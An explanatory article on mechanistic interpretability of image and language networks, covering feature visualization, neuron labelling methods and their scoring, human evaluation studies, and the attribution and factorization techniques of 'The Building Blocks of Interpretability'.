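# Explaining neural networks by their internal units: neurons, multimodal neurons and circuits

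## Hidden layers, neurons and features

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Engineers choose the number of layers and how they connect. A training procedure sets the weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. The finished network may classify pictures very well, but nobody wrote down the method it uses, and its weights are a long list of unlabeled numbers.

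Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out that method by studying the network's internal parts. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from AI companies and universities, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) count someone as understanding a network's decision-making if knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other practical goal. The hidden layers of a network are harder to understand than the input and output layers on either side of them. In an image classifier, the input layer holds the red, green and blue values of each pixel, and the output layer holds a probability for each possible label.

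### What a layer computes

A hidden layer consists of neurons. A neuron is one small calculation that outputs a single number, its activation, for a given input. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinearity, a rule that keeps the output from being simply proportional to the input. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. For a neuron with three inputs:

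a = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A hypothetical neuron that responds to dogs' heads receives as inputs the activations of three neurons in the previous layer, which respond to floppy ears, snouts and wheels. Its weights for these inputs are 2, 1 and −3, and its bias is −0.2. A photograph of a dog beside a car might produce the inputs 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5. The sum is then 1.8 + 0.4 − 1.5 − 0.2 = 0.5, which ReLU leaves unchanged. In a second photograph, the wheel is more prominent and the third input rises to 0.9. The sum is now 1.8 + 0.4 − 2.7 − 0.2 = −0.7, so ReLU sets the activation to zero.

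That zero makes the neuron harder to explain. In the first photograph, raising the ear input by 0.1 raises the activation by 0.2. In the second, the same increase changes nothing, because the sum stays below zero. The ear input's effect depends on the other inputs, so no single number describes it for every photograph. Networks still need a nonlinearity, because without one any stack of layers would be equivalent to one large weighted sum.

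A layer runs many such calculations in parallel, and the next layer takes the results as its inputs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) based a research programme on this structure. If each neuron is a weighted combination of neurons in the previous layer, followed by ReLU, then a researcher who understands the neurons in both layers should be able to make sense of the weights between them. The paper uses "circuit" to mean a set of features and the weights that connect them.

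### InceptionV1 and the cube of activations

Much of the early work concerned one network, InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, designed it for that year's ImageNet challenge, a competition to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. It has 22 layers with weights. The winning entry had a top-5 error of 6.67 per cent, meaning that for about one image in fifteen, the correct category was not among its five best guesses. The entry averaged the results of seven versions of the network over 144 crops of each image. One version with one crop had an error of 10.07 per cent. Interpretability researchers study a single network of this kind.

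InceptionV1 appealed to researchers partly because it is small by present standards. The online journal Distill, which published much of this work, estimated that the network had around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group of people to go through one by one. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) said they also used it because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful", though they did not yet know why. Because researchers picked a network that was easy to read, their results may make interpretation look easier than it is for other networks. Olah and Cammarata's group later found a few simple features, such as curve detectors, in several other image networks, but described their evidence that features recur across networks as anecdotal.

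InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each layer applies the same detectors, with the same weights, at every position of the image. Each detector is called a channel. A layer's activations therefore form a three-dimensional block, which Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues describe as a cube. Two axes give the position, the third gives the channel, and each cell holds one activation. In the layer called mixed4d, or 4d, the cube measures 14 × 14 positions by 528 channels, so one photograph produces 103,488 activations. Of those channels, 288 read a 3 × 3 patch with 144 numbers at each point, so each of their neurons adds up 1,296 weighted inputs, compared with three for the invented dog-head neuron.

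Fixing a position in the cube gives 528 activations for one spot in the picture. Fixing a channel gives a 14 × 14 map of where one detector responded. Fixing both picks out one neuron, though researchers often use "neuron" for a whole channel. Distill's figure of 10,000, for example, counts each channel once, however many positions it has.

The channels respond to different features at different depths. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) maps the activations that a million images produced in InceptionV1. Textures and simple patterns dominate an early layer, mixed3b. In a middle layer, mixed4c, the map has separate regions for sand and water, both of which support the label "sandbar". By mixed5b, just before the output, the two regions have merged.

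Language models use a different design, the transformer. Their input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Attention heads move information between positions, so that the calculation at the end of "the capital of Italy is" can draw on "Italy". Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers then process each position separately, using weighted sums and a nonlinearity, often a smoother variant of ReLU. Researchers usually call the hidden units in these MLP layers the neurons of a language model. A last step turns the final list of numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The neuron is a less obvious unit of study in language models than in image networks, since Sharkey and colleagues report evidence that transformers spread some representations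 over several attention heads, or even several layers.

### Directions and features

Single neurons may be the wrong unit for explaining image networks too. An alternative is a direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. If two neurons have activations of 0.5 and 0.2, the direction with weights 0.6 and 0.8 has the value 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.46. A single neuron is the direction with a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on every other neuron. *Activation Atlases* compares neurons to letters and their common combinations to words. The 26 letters are enough to write English, but a list of common words gives a far better idea of what English can express.

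Directions in a layer can reveal features that are not apparent from individual neurons. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) searched the network's early layers for useful directions and found additional curve detectors, although other researchers had already studied that part of the network closely. Some neurons are also polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things, perhaps because the layer stores more features than it has neurons (superposition).

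A feature is a property of the input that a neuron or direction tracks, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Many researchers also use the word for the neuron or direction itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates the two senses using a distinction from the philosophy of mind between a vehicle, the internal thing that carries information, and its content, the outside condition that information is about. For example, "the network has a floppy-ear feature" might mean only that the network registers floppy ears somehow, or that someone has located the unit that does it.

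Even a well-founded label omits detail. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues found several floppy-ear detectors in GoogLeNet, which appeared to differ in the droopiness and length of the ears they detected and in what surrounded the ears. The label "floppy ear" fits all of these detectors but doesn't capture the differences between them.

### Explaining a decision by its inputs or by its units

When the network labels a photograph "Labrador retriever", the most common kind of explanation refers to the input. A saliency map, for instance, is a heat map laid over the photograph that highlights the pixels that most influenced the label. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues think pixels make poor units of explanation, because a pixel's meaning depends on its neighbours, is lost under simple changes of brightness or contrast, and is far from any idea like "dog". They propose asking whether a floppy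 ear detected at a given spot contributed to the label. Such explanations list the internal units that responded, the feature each unit tracks, and each unit's attribution, which is an estimate of how much it contributed to the output.

People can understand the terms of such an explanation, but each term depends on somebody's interpretation of a neuron, which may be mistaken. Explanations in terms of pixels avoid this problem because identifying a pixel requires no interpretation.

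Explanations also differ in scope. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish research into why a model made one particular decision from research into how it solves a whole class of problems, and they use the term "mechanistic interpretability" only for the latter. Someone who has been refused a loan wants to know about one decision, which a sound general account may not explain well. The same review cites experiments in which a circuit matched a network's average performance on a task well but its performance on individual examples poorly.

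### Correlation, cause and reason

Researchers make claims of very different strength about internal units, and these claims are easy to confuse. The weakest is that a unit correlates with a concept, as when the ear neuron's activation is high for pictures of floppy ears. Researchers can support this claim by looking through the images that produce high activations, or by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the activations. But Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, and they would use probes only to generate hypotheses.

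Saying that a unit causes the output is a stronger claim, and testing it requires an intervention. One option is ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of the network to see what changes. In the first photograph of the dog and the car, setting the ear input to zero lowers the dog-head neuron's sum from 0.5 to −1.3, which switches the neuron off. In the second photograph, the same ablation lowers the sum from −0.7 to −2.5, and the activation stays at zero. The ear neuron was equally active in both photographs, but ablating it changed the dog-head neuron's activation only in the first, a difference that an average over thousands of photographs would hide.

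Saying that the unit's role is the reason for the decision is a further claim. For the ear neuron, it means that the neuron affected the output and that a floppy ear activated it in this case. A successful ablation shows only that the neuron affected the output. Olah and colleagues report that InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, so showing that this neuron raised a score does not establish that the image contained a cat.

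Misleading cases can be subtler than that. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) generated images to elicit the label "dumbbell" from one of Google's networks. The images showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They suggested that the training photographs may never have included a dumbbell without an arm holding it. A researcher could show that this network's "dumbbell" output rises when dumbbells are present, and find units whose removal lowers it, but still be wrong to attribute a given photograph's label to the dumbbell alone, because the arm may have contributed.

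### From visualization to circuits

The research programme began with pictures of what single units respond to. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) searched for the input that makes one hidden unit respond most strongly. They trained small networks on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images 12 pixels square. For each unit, they ran the search from nine random images and were surprised that most of the searches reached roughly the same pattern. They took this as a sign that people could interpret such networks one unit at a time.

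In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues released free tools for watching activations change in response to webcam video and for producing more recognisable images of features at each layer. The dumbbell images appeared the same year, and Google then published the code for making such images under the name DeepDream. In a blog post also titled *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) recall that DeepDream grew into a small art movement while they kept working on the original research question.

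The journal *Distill* published the results of that research. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) used images to show what GoogLeNet's channels respond to. *Building Blocks* followed in 2018 and the activation atlases in 2019. *Zoom In* began a series of articles on circuits in March 2020. *Distill* announced a hiatus in July 2021.

The circuits series presents its work as "early stage exploratory research". *Zoom In* calls its founding claims "deliberately speculative": that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights join features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. It also compares interpretability to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described as a field without a paradigm, whose members do not agree on what to study, how to study it or how to judge the results.

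Much of that was still true five years later. Sharkey and colleagues listed the nature of features among the field's most important open questions, and regretted that its researchers had so often mistaken hypotheses for conclusions. Williams and colleagues observe that the field mainly aims to inform researchers and developers, and does not directly address end-users or the public.

The law does have to address them. A person disadvantaged by an automated decision needs an explanation she can follow, and a judge needs to know whether that explanation is true of the decision and whether another expert would reach the same explanation. What would make an explanation based on neurons, features and circuits reliable enough to meet a legal duty or withstand challenge in court?

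## How researchers work out what one neuron responds to

A description of a neuron, such as "responds to dog fur", is useful if it lets someone predict the neuron's activation on inputs they have not tried. Researchers find these descriptions by generating an image that activates the neuron strongly, by searching a dataset for real inputs that do so, or by having a program match the neuron's activations to a list of concepts. Tests of all these methods have given mixed results.

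### Generating an image

Feature visualization keeps a trained network's weights fixed and changes the image to make a number chosen by the researcher, called the objective, as large as possible. *Feature Visualization* lists several objectives, including a single neuron's activation and the combined activations of a whole channel, which most of the article's images use. For an output label such as "Labrador retriever", the article recommends using the label's raw score instead of its probability, because a search can raise the probability just by lowering the other labels' scores.

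The search starts from random noise. At each step, a program computes the gradient, which gives the effect on the objective of a small increase in each pixel value, and then moves every value in the direction that helps:

new x = x + η · ∂a/∂x

Here x is the image, a is the objective and η is the step size. If raising one pixel's red value by 0.01 would raise the objective by 0.002, the gradient for that value is 0.2. With a step size of 0.05, the red value goes up by 0.01. The article's images took 2,560 steps with Adam, a refinement of this rule.

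Without further restrictions, the search produces fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly but resembles nothing in a photograph. Researchers therefore add regularization to keep the image legible. One kind penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels or blurs the image at each step, though this also discourages genuine edges. Another kind shifts, scales and rotates the image slightly before each step, so only patterns that survive these changes build up. The article's recipe shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, then shifted it again. A third kind uses a second model, trained on real images, to keep the results realistic. This gives the most photographic images, but viewers may not be able to tell which details come from the network under study and which from the second model. Researchers using different settings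 can get different pictures of the same neuron.

A single picture may also show only part of what activates a neuron. For one channel in the layer mixed4a, the first image suggested the top of a dog's head, with both eyes visible. The researchers then generated several images at once and added a diversity term, which rewards the images for differing from each other. To compute it, they recorded how strongly each pair of channels responded together in each image:

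G(i, j) = sum over all positions of aᵢ · aⱼ

They then penalized the similarity between the resulting tables of numbers. Some of the new images had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron was really responding to fur texture. Photographs from the dataset were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. However, this diversity term can itself introduce irrelevant details, including eyes, because it pushes the images to differ.

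### Do the images help people predict activations?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with volunteers in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants studied reference images for one channel of InceptionV1, a convolutional neural network (CNN). Some of the images activated the channel strongly and others weakly. Participants then chose which of two photographs activated the channel more, so guessing would be right half the time. The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82 per cent of the time when the references were feature visualizations, and 92 per cent when they were ordinary photographs, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline. Correct answers were also 3.7 seconds faster on average with the photographs.

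A second experiment, with 23 people, confirmed the advantage of photographs. People who knew the technique did no better than lay people, which is encouraging for showing such images to the public. But the task was easy by design, because the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's activations.

Defenders of feature visualization had also claimed that an optimized image should contain only what matters for activating the neuron. In photographs, dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so a viewer cannot tell which of the two activates the neuron. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim with 323 crowdworkers. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different area. One patch reduced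 the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the channel strongly.

Participants were right 60 per cent of the time with no reference images, 67 per cent with feature visualizations, and 66 to 67 per cent with photographs or a mixture of the two. A simple rule that used no references, choosing the copy whose covered area had the least contrast, scored 63 per cent. The experiment doesn't support the idea that feature visualizations are better at isolating causes, though finer interventions than the square patches might reveal a difference.

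### Visualizations that mislead

A network's owner can also make feature visualizations misleading. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built what they call a fooling circuit into InceptionV1. The circuit contains a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images produced during feature visualization. These are easy to tell apart because the visualization search starts from noise. The circuit also receives signals from two existing units, one that responds to feathers and one to donuts. When the input is a photograph, the classifier pushes the donut signal below zero, so ReLU removes it and the feather signal passes through. When the input is synthetic, the circuit removes the feather signal instead. The resulting unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a donut.

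The researchers did this to every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.146 to 68.744 per cent. They used a second method on another network, ResNet-50, to make all 512 units in one layer produce nearly identical pictures without changing its accuracy. They give the example of a company that wants to hide part of its model's behaviour from a regulator, and conclude that an outside auditor cannot rely on feature visualizations. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023) studies the same risk of "fairwashing", which means using manipulated explanations to make a model look acceptable.

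Most networks contain no such trick, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified InceptionV1. If a visualization of the label "cat" shows how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. But through the first two-thirds of the layers, activations from visualizations and photographs of the same class were about as different as activations from photographs of unrelated classes. The similarity rose only in the last third. This test covered the units for output labels, whose meaning is known, so the result may not apply to every hidden neuron.

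The team's third argument is mathematical. If a neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 1, someone who guesses 0.5 for every image will never be wrong by more than 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing the images with the highest and lowest activations cannot guarantee a smaller error. It also cannot guarantee a correct answer to whether a new image's activation is closer to the top or the bottom of the range. The proof concerns the worst case, and the volunteers who scored 82 per cent show that the pictures do carry information about at least some trained networks. Geirhos and colleagues accept using feature visualization to suggest hypotheses, but advise against using it to confirm them.

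### Real examples and the range of activations

Photographs did at least as well as feature visualizations in these experiments, and they need no regularization. But researchers usually look only at the few photographs that activate a neuron most, and these can be unrepresentative of the rest.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, measured the problem by giving more than 1,900 crowdworkers a task like that of the 2020 study, covering 767 units in nine networks. With photographs as references, people scored about 80 per cent on all nine, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. For two of the networks, the researchers then made the test slightly harder by keeping the same reference images but drawing the strongly activating test photograph from around the 99th percentile of activations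 instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply, and with feature visualizations as references it was close to chance. Although the 99th percentile is still high, 12,000 images in a dataset of 1.2 million lie above it. The harder test would have been unfair if the strongest images had formed a separate group with its own peak, but the researchers found that the activations tapered off smoothly.

*Feature Visualization* had already suggested the remedy, which is to look at examples from across the whole range of activations. The choice of dataset also matters. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through BERT, a language model, and looked at the ten from each source with the highest activations. By "neuron" they meant one of the 768 numbers in the final layer's summary of a sentence. In data from the website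 Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or bag.

Other neurons gave results similar to neuron 221's. Both annotators saw a pattern in the top sentences for 20 of the 25 neurons examined, and the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources. Annotators also found patterns for 27 of 33 random directions, but for only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences. The researchers attribute the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten at the far end of almost any direction tend to share a theme. Each source occupies its own region, so the theme differs between sources. The annotators also contributed to the illusion, since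 some reported patterns far more readily than others. The study did find some stable meaning, since the frequency of certain words rose or fell steadily as the same neuron's activation increased in all four sources. The researchers recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

### Labels from an overlap score

With pictures and examples, a person still has to decide what they have in common. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated that step for image networks. They assembled a dataset called Broden, in which people had marked the pixels that belong to each of many concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. For each channel, their program finds the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of its activations exceed. It enlarges the channel's activation map to the size of the image and marks the area above the threshold. It then compares this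 area with the marked area for each of 1,197 concepts, using a score called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area in both ÷ area in either

The same calculation works with whole images. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 images, a concept appears in 200, and 60 images are in both groups. Together, the two groups contain 100 + 200 − 60 = 240 different images, so the overlap is 60/240 = 0.25.

If that is the highest score, the neuron gets the concept as its label. The label leaves out the 40 images on which the neuron fired without the concept and the 140 images that contain the concept but did not activate the neuron. The 40 images might share a second concept, which would make the neuron polysemantic, or they might share nothing that the dataset labels. The threshold also discards how activations vary below it, and the score does not measure the neuron's effect on the network's output.

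Bau and colleagues count a channel as a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04. In the example above, 12 shared images would be enough, since 12/288 is about 0.042. The label would then fit only 12 of the 100 images on which the neuron fired. The real score measures overlap in pixels, and a coarse activation map will rarely match an object's outline closely, so a low cutoff is understandable. But readers can't tell from the label "lamp" alone whether the score was 0.05 or 0.5.

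Different labels can also describe the same pattern. For one channel, the program's label was "crosswalk" and a person's was "horizontal lines". In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older image network, raters accepted 71 per cent of the program's labels and 91 per cent of those written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37 and 82 per cent, partly because Broden had few suitable words for simple patterns.

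Network Dissection also produced evidence that single neurons are a sensible unit of study, at least in image networks. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of them that preserved all the information, and the number of distinct concepts the program detected fell by 80 per cent. In BERT, however, random directions had seemed as meaningful as neurons. The two studies used different tests as well as different networks. The BERT annotators only had to find a common theme in ten sentences, whereas Network Dissection requires a match with a marked concept across a whole dataset.

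CLIP-Dissect, a method from 2023, does not need marked pixels. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to estimate how well each word in a long list fits each image, and then picks the word whose fit best tracks the neuron's activations. This allows a wider range of labels, but some are unhelpful, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic" for neurons in ResNet-50.

### Which scores to trust

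Researchers developed methods for labelling neurons faster than they agreed on how to grade the labels. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 ways of grading them. They illustrate the problem with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that responds to pets.

| Proposed label | Share of activating images that fit the label | Share of fitting images that activate the neuron | Overlap (IoU) |
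|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first measure scores "pet" and "animal" equally because it ignores the animals that don't activate the neuron. The second gives a perfect score to "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Only the overlap is highest for the right label, "pet".

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two general tests. One makes a correct label too narrow by deleting half of its occurrences at random, and the other makes it too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. Five of the 18 scores passed both tests: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, F1 and AUPRC. Perhaps the most common check is to show people the strongest examples and ask whether the label fits. It failed because it amounts to the first measure in the table. The raters who judged Network Dissection's labels did this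 kind of check, so their 71 per cent does not rule out labels that are too broad.

### Descriptions written by language models

A fixed list of concepts cannot contain every feature, so many researchers now have a language model write the description. In 2023, Bills and colleagues introduced a way to score these descriptions for neurons in language models. A model given only the description predicts the neuron's activation at each token of a text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Correlation passes the two tests above when researchers compute it on representative text. Bills and colleagues computed it on a mixture of top examples and random ones, and Oikarinen and colleagues found that this kind of sampling fails.

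*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) still follows this practice. It gives a language model up to five samples that strongly activate a unit and has it complete the sentence "this neuron activates for ...". A second prompt tests the description on new positive samples and random negative ones. The score is F1, which balances the first two measures in the table. (In the example with 240 images, F1 would be 2 × 60/(100 + 200) = 0.4.) Adding heat maps of where the model's attention fell typically raised F1 by about 0.2. The paper instructs the language model to write one specific sentence without hedging, so a unit that responds to two unrelated things still gets a single confident description.

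*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses multiple-choice tests. In one, a language model sees the evidence about a unit and must pick its description from a list of ten. In another, it reads a description and must pick the five text excerpts, out of ten, that activated the unit. The other five strongly activated other units, which makes them harder to rule out than random text. Still, a description can fit the evidence better than the other nine without being accurate.

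Some recent methods cover what earlier labels omitted. *ADAG* (2026) describes both the tokens that activate a group of neurons and the continuations it makes more or less likely. A language model tests the second description by using it to predict the group's effect on each possible continuation, on a scale from −10 to 10. *Letting the neural code speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to the brains of macaque monkeys, using "digital twins", which are computer models of neurons in two visual areas. A program captions the images that activate a neuron most and least, proposes a description, generates new images from it and measures the twin's response. Most neurons in both areas had a concise description that passed this check, though words captured what suppresses a neuron less well in V1, the simpler area.

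### What a statistical guarantee assumes

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer the first mathematical guarantees for neuron labels. They treat labelling as machine learning in reverse: training searches for a network that fits a human concept, and labelling searches for a human concept that fits a neuron. Existing theory about how far a result on a sample can differ from the truth then applies to labels too. If the score is accuracy, meaning the share of images on which neuron and concept agree, then with probability 1 − δ every candidate's measured score is within r of its true value:

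r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

Here |C| is the number of candidate concepts and n is the number of images. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 images and 95 per cent confidence, r is about 0.023. The winning label's true score is then at most 0.046 below the best candidate's.

For IoU, only the images on which the neuron fires or the concept appears count towards n. The worked example has 240 such images, and with 1,000 candidates r rises to about 0.15, so the measured overlap of 0.25 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.10 to 0.40. Accuracy has a tighter bound but is a worse score, because a concept that never appears would be 95 per cent accurate for a neuron that fires on 5 per cent of images.

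The guarantee assumes that the list of concepts is finite and that the images are drawn independently from the population of interest. It covers only comparisons between labels on the list, so the best label may still be a poor one. The assumption about images is harder to satisfy. Yan and colleagues describe a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, with a neuron that seems to represent lung opacity but responds to one hospital's markings. If the test images came from a population in which the markings and opacity usually occur together, "lung opacity" would score well, and the guarantee would hold but not reveal the mistake.

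To measure stability, the researchers repeat the labelling on 100 random resamples of the same images and collect the most frequent labels until these account for 95 of the runs. On ResNet-50, Network Dissection's labels varied less than CLIP-Dissect's. The paper gives a lower bound on the probability that the collected set contains the right concept, if that concept is on the list and scores higher than every other by a fixed margin. The bound therefore doesn't apply to a neuron that responds equally to cats and cars. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent trials, although they all reuse the same images. Resampling one dataset doesn't show how a neuron behaves on another, so resampling Quora questions would not have revealed how neuron 221 behaved on Wikipedia.

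### Combining independent checks

Defenders of these methods concede much of this. *Feature Visualization* warned that the technique "by itself" would never give a completely satisfactory understanding. Defenders reply that different methods fail for different reasons, so agreement between them counts for more than any one result. For example, coincidences in a dataset need not affect an optimized image, and the side effects of regularization cannot affect a photograph. If three checks each had a one in five chance of supporting a wrong label, and their errors were independent, all three would support it less than 1 per cent of the time.

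Optimized images and top photographs are not independent evidence, because both come from the extreme end of a neuron's range. In the occlusion experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, people who saw both did no better than people who saw one. Geirhos and colleagues add that a network's owner can manipulate the top natural examples as well as the optimized images, so the combination may also mislead an auditor. A check adds more when it uses different evidence, such as new images made from the description, text from another source, or the neuron's effect on the output. The best-known example is the work on InceptionV1's curve detectors, for which researchers offered seven separate arguments, some based on the network's weights.

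## Combining neuron pictures, attribution and grouping to explain one decision

Even a good description of a neuron does not show whether the neuron mattered to a particular decision. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* addressed this problem in 2018 by combining feature visualization with attribution and a method for grouping neurons. The procedure attaches a picture to each of GoogLeNet's activations, estimates how much each activation contributed to a label, and then merges the activations into a few groups. In one of the paper's main examples, the interface compares the labels "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat" for a photograph of a puppy and a kitten.

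### The semantic dictionary

The accompanying blog post, also called *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, points out that a statement like "neuron 538 fired a little bit" is little help, even to experts, and that "the floppy ear detector fired" is more useful. A semantic dictionary translates the first kind of statement into the second. For a position on the puppy's head in the layer mixed4d, a program reads the 528 activations, pairs each one with the feature visualization of its channel, and sorts the pairs from strongest to weakest activation. A viewer might recognise the pictures at the top of the list as a floppy ear, a dog's snout or fur.

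The researchers also made one picture of the combined activations at each position. These pictures form a grid that follows the layout of the photograph, with larger cells where the activations are stronger. Grids from successive layers show edges first, then more complex shapes and parts of animals.

The article uses pictures rather than words because words lose detail and some features, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water, have no common name. For a network that processes sound, the entries could be audio clips.

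But the dictionary shows the same picture however strongly a neuron activates, and that picture represents what activates the neuron most. Zimmermann and colleagues found that people's predictions from such pictures fell close to chance for activations only a little below the maximum. The top entries in a dictionary are therefore more reliable than those further down.

### Attribution by position and by channel

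The dictionary lists what the network detected but not what affected the label. For that, the researchers multiplied each activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the label's score rises as that activation rises:

attribution(p, c) = A(p, c) · ∂y/∂A(p, c)

Here A(p, c) is the activation of channel c at position p, and y is the label's score.

The formula is exact when the score is a weighted sum of activations. Suppose the Labrador score is 3 × (floppy ear) + 2 × (snout) − 1 × (pointed ear) + 0.5, and the three activations are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The score is 2.4 + 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 3.7, and the attributions are 2.4, 1.0 and −0.2. Setting the floppy-ear activation to zero lowers the score from 3.7 to 1.3, a drop equal to its attribution. GoogLeNet's last step has this form. The network averages each channel of its last hidden layer over all positions, then computes a weighted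 sum for each label. For earlier layers such as mixed4d, the formula is only an approximation.

One photograph produces 103,488 attributions in mixed4d for each label, so the researchers added them up in two ways. Adding over channels gives one number per position, which a saliency map can display. Adding over positions gives one number per channel. An invented example shows what each total hides:

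| Attribution to "Labrador retriever" | Floppy-ear channel | Fur channel | Total for position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppy's head | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Kitten's head | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Total for channel | 1.6 | 0.0 | 1.6 |

The position totals show that the puppy's head supported the label, but not whether the ears or the fur contributed. The channel totals make fur look irrelevant, although it mattered at both positions. The article calls both kinds of total "extremely lossy". Its interface partly reduces this loss by letting users point at a channel to see where in the photograph it responded. Users can also trace attribution between hidden layers, such as from a channel in mixed4d back to the earlier channels that contributed most to it.

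The researchers also adjusted the position maps to reduce noise. GoogLeNet uses max pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each small neighbourhood, so the gradient reaches only the input that supplied that number and produces checkerboard noise. The researchers divided that gradient among the inputs in proportion to their activations, and cancelled out the checkerboard pattern. The resulting maps are easier to read, but they no longer show the exact gradient of the network that labelled the photograph.

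### Grouping by matrix factorization

Instead of adding up whole rows or columns, a program can look for positions and channels that tend to be active together. The researchers flattened the cube of activations into a matrix A, with one row per position and one column per channel, and approximated it as a product of two smaller matrices:

A ≈ S · C, with every entry of S and C at least 0

For k groups in mixed4d, A is 196 × 528, S is 196 × k and C is k × 528. Each row of C gives the channel weights for one group, and the matching column of S gives that group's strength at each position. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) chooses S and C, with no negative entries, to minimize the squared difference between A and S · C. NMF suits GoogLeNet because ReLU never outputs a negative number, and the researchers found that its groups seemed more meaningful than those from methods that allow negative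 entries.

A small invented matrix shows how it works:

| Activation | Floppy ear | Fur | Snout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left ear | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Right ear | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Nose | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Two groups reproduce the matrix exactly. An "ear" group has the recipe (2, 1, 0), with strength 2 at the left ear, 1 at the right ear and 0 at the nose. A "nose" group has the recipe (0, 1, 3) and appears only at the nose. Fur belongs to both groups, which neither a single row nor a single column could express. The attribution of a group is the sum, over all positions and channels, of its share of each activation times the gradient:

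attribution(g) = Σ S(p, g) · C(g, c) · ∂y/∂A(p, c)

A few groups cannot reproduce everything in a real layer. With six groups, S and C hold 4,344 numbers in place of 103,488, and the explanation omits whatever they fail to reproduce. Minimizing the error in the activations preserves large activations, which may not be the influential ones. A faint response to a collar could affect the label more than the response to a large patch of fur. The article therefore suggests factorizing the attributions to explain what caused the present output, and the gradients to find what would change it.

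The groups also apply to only one photograph, and the article warns against reusing them on another, so explanations of decisions about different photographs use different groups. An analyst who asks for five groups instead of six will get a different explanation of the same decision.

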